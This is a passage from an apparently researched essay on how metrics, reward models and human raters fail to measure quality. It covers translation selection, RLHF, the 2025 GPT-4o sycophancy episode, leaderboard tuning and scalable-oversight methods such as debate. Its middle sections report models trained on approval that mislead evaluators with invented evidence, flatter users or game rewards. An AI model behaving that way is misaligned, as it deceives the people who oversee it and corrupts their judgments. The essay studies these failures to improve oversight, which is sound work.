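Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference, and the candidates serve as references for one another. The program scores each candidate against all the others, averages the results and keeps the candidate with the highest average. If 120 of 128 candidates say that a shop closes on Monday and eight say Sunday, the eight match few of the others and get low averages. Scoring 128 candidates this way takes about 16,000 comparisons. At WMT in 2025, eleven teams told Kocmi and colleagues that they used MBR decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation separately.

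*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) compared the two methods for German and English. Reranked translations scored best on the quality-estimation metrics, but human raters placed them below the output of both MBR and ordinary decoding. Some of the reranked translations had grave errors or were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding offers some protection against such candidates because they differ from the rest, but not when many candidates share a mistake. When Kanojia and colleagues compared their top three candidates with one another, the number of chosen translations flagged as in the wrong language fell from 154 to 87.

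Teams knew they couldn't evaluate a system with the metric they had used to select its output, but some assumed a different metric would be safe. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this assumption. The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each passage and used various metrics to choose among them. The table compares the translations selected using MetricX to those from greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next word at each step. The scores are averages over 14 language pairs.

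| Evaluated with | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

MetricX predicted 58% fewer error points for the translations it was used to select. XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL, which were not used in the selection, also scored them higher. The string-matching metrics scored them lower, but few researchers would have worried about that alone, since BLEU and chrF also penalise good paraphrases.

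Raters then marked errors under MQM in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. The selected translations were significantly worse in four combinations of metric and language pair, including MetricX for Chinese–English, even though other neural metrics scored these translations as significantly better. Three neural metrics could therefore have shown an improvement where human raters saw a decline.

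One Chinese passage says a seller hasn't shipped an item and can only send it in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave a slightly awkward but accurate translation. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL chose a smoother one in which the seller didn't have the item in stock, and the rater gave it 10 points for accuracy errors. For most language pairs, selection with a single metric made accuracy worse, while fluency generally improved in languages with plenty of training data. Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR output. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from fluency, which newer language models already have.

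An ensemble that averaged each candidate's rank across several metrics worked better, producing translations with significantly fewer errors than greedy decoding. A flawed candidate now has to rank highly on several metrics to be chosen. This protection is limited because metrics share many of their errors, as the comparison of system pairs from WMT 2019 showed.

These results come from one old model, and each translation had a single rater. Across the rated translations, every individual metric still correlated positively with quality, with a Kendall's tau between 0.03 and 0.34. The reversals occurred when the metrics were used to compare selected output with unselected output, which is the comparison a developer needs to decide whether selection helps.

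### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

The same problem affected a whole competition the following year. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined three learned metrics with two language models that graded translations using a prompt called GEMBA. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked first in every language pair that went on to human evaluation except English–Bhojpuri, where the ranking relied on a string-matching metric alone.

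Human raters put it lower in most pairs. The table shows seven of them. The positions count the human translation as a competitor, and a range means the significance tests did not determine the exact position.

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine translation | Position of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
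| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

The automatic ranking had put the system first in 15 pairs. In the human ranking, it shared first place in two of these (Italian and Korean), and its rank range started between second and fifth in ten. The organisers describe it as considerably worse than the top systems, which fits Icelandic and Japanese better than Chinese or Czech. The automatic ranking overrated the system, but it was still a good one, ranking best in the category for small open models in ten pairs.

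Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT dropped because of how it was trained. Its developers had used reinforcement learning with XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA as the reward, and the automatic ranking included a smaller version of XCOMET, as well as GEMBA with different language models. Other systems that used metrics in training or reranking also dropped. The English–Czech scores support this explanation. XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi all placed Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both language models placed Gemini slightly ahead, as the human raters did. The error had spread to MetricX and CometKiwi, which the organisers don't list among the training rewards, much as it spread between metrics in the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues.

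We can't tell whether the training made the translations worse, because nobody rated a version of the model without it. The training may have improved them by less than the metrics indicated.

The automatic ranking came closest to reversing the raters' ranking in Egyptian Arabic. Among the 18 machine systems, it put 60 pairs in the same order as the raters and 90 in the opposite order, with three ties in the human scores. A random ranking would do this badly or worse about one time in eight, so the result is suggestive at most. The learned metrics receive no label for the target language, so they probably missed that many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, for which the raters marked them down. The top four systems in the automatic ranking all scored below 4 with the raters. GPT-4.1 and Command A, which the organisers had simply prompted, scored 77 and 74. They may have done better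 because they followed instructions better, so this isn't a clean test of training on metrics.

### Language models as selectors

Teams have since turned to stronger scorers. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, replaced the metric with a language model that compares two candidates at a time. The model compares each pair from a set of eight candidates twice, with the order swapped, because some models favour whichever translation comes first or second. The system then selects the candidate with the best balance of wins and losses.

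They tested the method on about 200 paragraphs in each of two language pairs from 2025. For each paragraph they drew eight translations by different systems, and the scorer had to pick the one that raters scored highest. Random guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. Learned metrics picked the right translation for 14% to 18% of the paragraphs in English–Chinese and 11% to 18% in English–Russian. Two recent language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did so for 18% to 22% in English–Chinese and 36% to 37% in English–Russian.

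The language models' advantage in picking the single best Chinese translation was therefore small, but they ordered all eight candidates much better than the metrics did. Kendall's tau was at least 0.21 for these models and at most 0.05 for the metrics. Swapping the order of a pair also changed their verdict far less often. For Chinese, Gemini 3.5 Flash was inconsistent in about 13% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about half.

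The test may understate how well the metrics can judge translations that were not already selected using a metric. Some of the 2025 systems had chosen their translations for high scores on related metrics, and once every candidate has passed such a filter, the remaining differences in score are largely error. The test also compared translations by different systems, whereas the selector in the 2026 competition mostly chose among eight successive drafts by one model, which are likely to be more alike.

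A language model that judges translations can become a target as well. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used two such judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, for MBR decoding from Chinese into English. The translations each judge selected scored higher with that judge and lower on all the specialised translation metrics. Those metrics make errors too, so this doesn't prove that quality fell, but it is the same pattern of self-preference that learned metrics show.

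### From votes to a reward

Chatbot developers can't ask a person to judge each of the many answers a model writes during training, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgments. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and the reward model gives each answer a number, r. Training adjusts the network until the following formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible:

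P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model learns the sum V + S (visible quality plus surface appeal), because that sum had the same role in the earlier model of appeal as the difference in reward has here. If raters like confident answers, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and the votes don't show which part of the reward is quality.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour. This penalty limits the search, like a cap on the number of candidates.

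Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured this effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising them to different degrees against a reward model that predicted people's preferences, and then had people judge the summaries. People liked the summaries more after moderate optimisation. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the real one fell, until the reward model's scores correlated negatively with people's preferences, a reversal in the terms used for translation.

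Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the curve more closely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human rater and labelled the data on which they trained smaller ones. They then optimised against a small model and checked the result with the large one. They measured the distance from the original system as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gain in true reward followed these formulas:

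best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at the start, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly with the number of candidates, since d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Eight candidates give a d of 1.1, and a thousand give only 2.4. Selection therefore stays fairly close to the original system, while reinforcement learning can move much further from it.

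Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. But the experiment had no human raters. It treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, so it shows how a learned copy diverges from its original but not what happens when people make the mistakes.

### Training that misleads the evaluators

People can still notice a model's bad answers if it has learned to exploit only the reward model, but if the reward model has copied people's weaknesses, the same answers will fool them too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the second possibility with real evaluators.

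In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

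For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from public chatbot votes. The last row of the table covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
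| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. The evaluators approved more of its work because they caught fewer mistakes. The share of wrong programs they caught fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. Under the error-detection model described earlier, a system could produce about 35% more wrong programs without evaluators rating it lower, provided that false alarms stayed the same.

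The 58.5% is the most striking result, because guessing between the two options on each question would have been wrong only half the time. With 250 questions, chance alone moves such a figure by about 3 points, so the evaluators seem to have done worse than guessing. On this task, they seem to have leaned toward the wrong answer as well as becoming less able to tell the two options apart.

The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. When evaluators accepted a wrong answer, they were more often fully confident in it. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the original model's program was easier to reject, even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%.

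The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result. The evidence is weakest for programs, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

Three minutes was a very short limit for judging a long passage, and people with an hour might have caught many of the false arguments. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time or the evaluators' skill, so the experiment can't separate lack of ability from lack of time. The result still applies to any company that collects quick votes, because hurried judgments go into the training data like any others.

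The programming result also isn't strictly about human feedback. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. The reward approximated a reviewer short on time fairly well, but it was weaker than the checks most developers would use.

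Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. A model that can't get better at a task can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive, so stronger models might gain more from solving the problem. Another experiment in the paper partly answers this objection by showing that these models could improve. When Wen and colleagues rewarded them for actual correctness, correctness improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward had done little to encourage this.

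That comparison also suggests that newer training should reduce the effect when the reward comes from a proof checker or a demanding set of tests, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's weaknesses. But many tasks have no such check, and the two simple tests show that an automatic check can be as easy to satisfy as a hurried person. Changing the algorithm may help less. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that training directly on preference data might resist metric bias better than MBR decoding, but they expect similar problems because the data resemble those used to train metrics.

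### Flattery, length and style in public use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

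Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The trial measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up reward, whether people liked the answers, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem with the reward. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the update combined several changes, and the company didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up reward.

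Public voters also favor length and formatting. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added differences in length, headings, bold type and lists to the statistical model that turns votes into a ranking. Length had by far the largest effect. After controlling for these differences, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

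Adjusting for length can go too far, because a longer answer may be better because it contains more. But training can also make answers longer without adding content. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a model trained with a reward model based on StackExchange votes wrote longer but worse answers.

Developers can also raise a leaderboard score without any training, by testing many variants and picking the one rated highest. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on Chatbot Arena. TechCrunch reported that the public version came 32nd. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before the launch. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest rating would still have been about two standard errors too high on average, because the highest of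 many noisy ratings is usually one that chance has raised.

### When training reverses a ranking

A scorer that has only lost resolution makes errors in no particular direction, but training a system to please it can make those errors systematic. Suppose training changes the system's visible quality by v, its appeal by s, and its hidden quality, which the scorer can't detect, by h. The score then changes by v + s, and the true quality changes by v + h.

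If v is 2, s is 5 and h is 0, the score rises by 7 and quality by 2. The developer overestimates the progress, but the new version is still better. If h is −3 instead, the score still rises by 7 but quality falls by 1, so the scorer ranks the two versions in the wrong order. Between versions of one system, the score can therefore rise while quality falls only if hidden quality falls by more than visible quality rises. Kovacs and colleagues found such a loss where accuracy suffered for the sake of fluency.

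Rankings of different developers' systems can reverse more easily, because a worse system may score above a better one just by appealing more to the scorer. The team that trains hardest on the scorer gets an advantage unrelated to the quality of its work.

Early in training, a system makes many visible mistakes, and correcting them is often the easiest way to raise its score, so score and quality rise together. Once few visible mistakes remain, most of the available gains come from making the output more appealing or exploiting the scorer's blind spots. The risk that quality falls while the score rises is therefore greatest for systems that already look nearly perfect to the scorer, and it grows with further training on the same score.

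## Whether assistance lets weaker judges assess stronger systems

Most of the raters described so far worked without help. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided, and most of these methods use AI assistants. The argument is that a rater who can't find an error may still recognise it once someone points it out. If AI systems get better at pointing out errors as fast as their own errors get harder to see, people could go on judging systems more capable than themselves.

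To correct a rater's ranking, an assistant has to find errors the rater tends to miss. In the error model used earlier, system P made four errors and the rater noticed 10% of them, while system Q made two and the rater noticed 50%, so the worse system looked better. Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of finding any error, whether or not the rater notices it, and the rater accepts what it finds. The rater now counts 2.6 errors for P and 1.6 for Q, and ranks them correctly. If the assistant instead has the same blind spots as the rater, finding 10% of P's errors and 50% of Q's, the counts are 0.8 and 1.5. The rater then finds more errors in both systems but still ranks P above Q.

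### Testing help against experts

To measure whether assistance helps, researchers need questions that someone can answer correctly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues chose questions that experts can answer but that non-experts and the model often get wrong. The non-experts could question the model freely before answering, and the researchers used the experts' answers only to score the results. Non-experts who talked to the unreliable model did substantially better than those working alone, and also better than the model.

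The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a human judge to improve on its answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly. A judge who accepts every answer also scores 90. One who catches half of the ten wrong answers gains five points, but loses them all by rejecting five of the 90 right ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges given various kinds of assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted a strong model. To its authors' knowledge, no published test with human judges and a current frontier model had yet shown an oversight method beating simple consultation.

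### Critiques

The simplest kind of help is for a model to list the flaws in an answer and the rater to decide which are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) tested this. Labellers who saw the model's critiques reported more flaws at every level of severity, gave the answers lower ratings, and took only slightly longer. They used about as many of the model's critiques as unaided labellers wrote on their own, and edited only 15% of the ones they used. Most of the extra flaws were minor or involved missing content, and labellers found modestly more accuracy errors.

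The critique model had learned from the same pool of labellers, and the paper describes the method as a way to make them more careful. It should therefore help most where raters are inattentive, as many of WMT's English–Russian raters seem to have been. The result is weaker evidence that a critic can supply knowledge the raters lack. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the same project found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to critique. Critiques can keep up only if critics improve at least as much as answers become harder to critique.

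OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), evaluators preferred critiques by models to critiques by people in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. That preference could partly reflect the style of the critiques, but the models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, which is harder to attribute to style. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Most of those tasks didn't involve code, even though the critic had trained only on code.

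The critics also described bugs that did not exist. These false alarms do less harm when the rater can check them. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 16 of those and 20 of the 80 sound ones. A reviewer who trusts every warning rejects 20 sound programs and 16 buggy ones, while a reviewer who can run the code and test each alleged bug rejects only the 16 and loses only time to the false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so people did filter out some of the false alarms.

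### Debate

A rater who can't test a critique can only rely on what the critic says. Debate gives the critic an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method, in which two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A judge might need to understand very little of a dispute to settle it. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The honest system asks its opponent for the intermediate result after step 512. If that figure is wrong, the opponent's first mistake is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. Ten such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check by hand. This works because the honest system can tell at each point which half contains the mistake.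 Arguments about law or medicine can't always be divided this way, and a dishonest system may offer a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

In the best-known success, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters argued over questions about stories that they could read and the judge could not. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges answered 76% correctly with a debate and 48% without. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges gained evidence they could easily trust as well as arguments.

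Debate helps judges less consistently when no information is hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges who saw everything the debaters saw did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to simulate debaters with superior ability, but one well-chosen passage can close a gap in information and can't give a layperson a mathematician's training.

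The people tested in two recent trials often held a mistaken belief, but no text was hidden from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a single AI adviser assigned an answer to defend. When the adviser argued against their existing belief, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

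Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them would know well, such as mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about their subject. In the debate group, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the comparison group, participants could question a single copy that defended an assigned answer, which could be true or false.

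| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant change, and that group happened to start below 50%, the level expected from guessing. With about 90 people, even its final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The evidence is stronger when the three groups that judged the debated statement itself are combined, because those roughly 320 people went from about 48% correct to about 59%, a gain that chance would rarely produce. Debate helped, but about two in five people still chose the false statement afterward.

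In both trials, the comparison with a single adviser favors debate because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, unlike a normal chatbot. *Confirmation bias* raises the same objection to earlier debate experiments. An adviser that argues for what it takes to be true may be right so often that agreeing with it is more accurate than judging a debate. The comparison is fairer when the adviser has an incentive to mislead, as a model trained on raters' approval may.

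Carro and colleagues found two easy ways to get more accurate verdicts from the judges. The first is to act only on confident verdicts. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, although a threshold of 85% left just 28% of the verdicts. The crowd workers, by contrast, stayed just as confident when they could no longer recognise GPT-3's writing. The second is to take a majority vote in small groups, which was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

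Replacing the people with weaker models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a debate can evidently confuse a judge that was doing well without it.

When all the judges on a panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those who were right but outvoted gave in more often than those who were wrong and outvoted (16.5% versus 8.6% in panels of seven). When the panel mixed different models, the pattern reversed (11.1% versus 27.8%). The copies presumably share blind spots, much as translation metrics do.

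The size of the gap between judge and judged also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

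Those experiments used models that were already trained, whereas Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Carro and colleagues cite two early results from 2026. In one experiment, training debaters against a weaker judge made them more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward gaming than ordinary training on AI feedback.

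### Rules that say where to look

Critics and debaters look for errors after a system has produced its answer. An expert can also predict where systems will go wrong and tell the judge what to check. The Last Translation Benchmark, by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to 3,456 texts, recordings and images in 109 languages. Each comes with one or more verification rules, and a translation passes only if it satisfies all of them.

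One source sentence is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, since they hold a men's record, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as *sestry*, a feminine word that also means "sisters". The rule forbids *sestra* and similar words because they imply that the nurses are women. A judge who overlooked the clue when translating would probably overlook it again when grading. With the rule, even someone who knows hardly any Czech can spot the forbidden word.

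Under the rule, the judge has information that the system lacks, which is the reverse of the situation in the debate experiments.

Zouhar and colleagues tested several language models as judges, with and without the rules. They also had 22 people fluent in both languages rate a sample of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. The table shows the results for one of the weaker judges, GPT-5.4 Mini. The second column gives the percentage of translations it judged to satisfy all the rules. The other columns give average scores out of 100.

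| Translator | GPT-5.4 Mini, with rules | GPT-5.4 Mini, no rules | People, no rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 91.3 | 61.9 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 17.5 | 75.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21.6 | 72.9 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 11.0 | 71.5 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.2 | 76.9 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 3.7 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

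Without the rules, GPT-5.4 Mini put only 9 of the 21 pairs of translators in the same order as the people. It placed its own translations first and the human ones last. With the rules, its order matched theirs on 20 pairs, and the remaining pair was close. Yet the other judges found that its own translations satisfied the rules for only 3% to 7% of the texts. This is unusually direct evidence that a judge can assess work far beyond its own ability if someone has told it what to look for.

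The people produced the same ranking before they saw any rules, so the agreement isn't circular. Kendall's tau with the human ranking averaged 0.91 across models with rules, 0.35 across models without them and 0.16 across conventional metrics. But these figures cover only seven translators of very different quality, so they don't show that rules let a judge distinguish two nearly equal systems.

One conventional metric, a version of COMET that scores without a reference, almost completely reversed the people's ranking. It gave the human translations its lowest average and Google Translate its highest, and it matched the people's order for only one pair. Contributors had chosen texts for which the translation that first comes to mind is wrong, and the metric apparently gave that translation high scores. Ordinary texts contain fewer such passages, so the metric would do better on them.

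The rules also changed people's ratings. When raters could see them, the human translations' lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 23. Some raters had probably missed the errors, and others may have thought them less serious than the contributor who wrote the rule did. Part of the increase also comes from the study's design, because that contributor also wrote the human translation.

Writing the rules requires someone who could have judged the translation without them. A contributor submits a text, writes a correct translation, studies the output of up to ten systems and describes their errors. The platform accepts the example only if nearly all the systems fail and the human translation passes. A second person who knows both languages then checks that the errors are serious and that an expert translator could have avoided them. The project had 260 contributors. Because any later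 system can be tested against the same rules, their expertise can be applied to many more translations than it would be in an ordinary rating campaign.

Models can't yet write these rules well themselves. When Zouhar and colleagues gave translation models human-written rules, the average success rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models wrote their own rules first, it rose only to 12.9%. The models could produce most of the right translations, but they couldn't write rules for difficulties they had failed to identify.

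A translation can pass the rules and still be wrong. For example, a Czech version with male nurses who share the 200-metre record would satisfy the rule about *sestra*. The crowd workers who checked summaries fact by fact faced a similar limit, since they agreed well on whether a fact was present, but the list of facts could be poor. Judges also misapply rules. GPT-5.4 Mini rejected about 9% of the human translations, all of which had passed when their authors submitted them. Zouhar and colleagues also ask developers not to train on the published rules, because systems could learn to avoid only the listed errors.

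### Machine-checked proofs

Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case of a weak judge assessing a stronger system. The formal statement of the theorem acts as the rule, and an error elsewhere can't pass because every line must follow from earlier lines by fixed logical steps. The core of a proof checker such as Lean only has to recognise those steps, which takes no mathematical insight. A simple program can therefore judge a prover more capable than any mathematician, whether or not the prover is honest and however persuasive it is.

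People still have to check the formal statement, because its definitions can differ from ordinary usage in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which have no negatives. A theorem that uses such a subtraction may be true and still not mean what a reader assumes. The statement of a famous conjecture can fit into a few lines that many specialists can inspect, but new research often needs new definitions, which take more checking.

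### Work that nobody can check yet

A research proposal has no formal statement and no known list of errors. Its value depends partly on how the research turns out, but the judge has to decide before anyone has done it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such decisions about AI safety research. Anthropic explains in its summary of the study that human judgment is the only standard for tasks this hard to verify, so the test measures how often a model agrees with experienced researchers.

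Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. When two proposals were compared by score, researchers from different pairs initially agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, close to chance. The benchmark therefore keeps only 92 comparisons in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of those choices.

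The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing could produce. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because a model guessing on 92 comparisons will score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, and the best of 19 independent guessers should reach about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, so luck may not be the whole explanation. In November 2026, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so newer models have not so far been better judges on this task.

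The 77% applies only to comparisons selected for a clear preference, so it doesn't mean that researchers can usually tell which of two proposals is better. It may also understate what they could do with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and objected that the models had used few tokens and could not search the web. Because models are scored on agreement with the researchers, a model with better judgment would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong.

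Models do much better when they can test their choices by experiment. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, each with a measurable score. The model chose experiments, a separate program ran them, and the model decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. The two results don't conflict, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing the problem. Poor choices in *TasteVal* also show up in the next result, whereas it may take months to find out that a proposal was a poor choice.

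Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A good critic could help with all of these. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. An assistant can set out the arguments on such questions, but the researchers would have to wait for experiments to show whose expectations were right, and experiments would not settle how to weigh the criteria.

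## How to find out that raters have stopped measuring quality

Comparisons with human raters revealed the failure of BLEU, and comparisons with professional translators revealed the failure of crowd raters. In both cases a better judge was already available, but no obviously better judge exists for professional translators or for the specialists who referee research proofs. AI assistance doesn't solve this problem, because researchers test it by comparing aided non-experts with experts. Testing whether the best judges still measure quality therefore requires evidence that doesn't depend on a better judge.

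### Planted errors

Someone who inserts an error into a text knows where it is, even if they are no better at judging texts than the raters. The share of inserted errors that raters catch is an estimate of their detection rate, the d in the model of missed errors.

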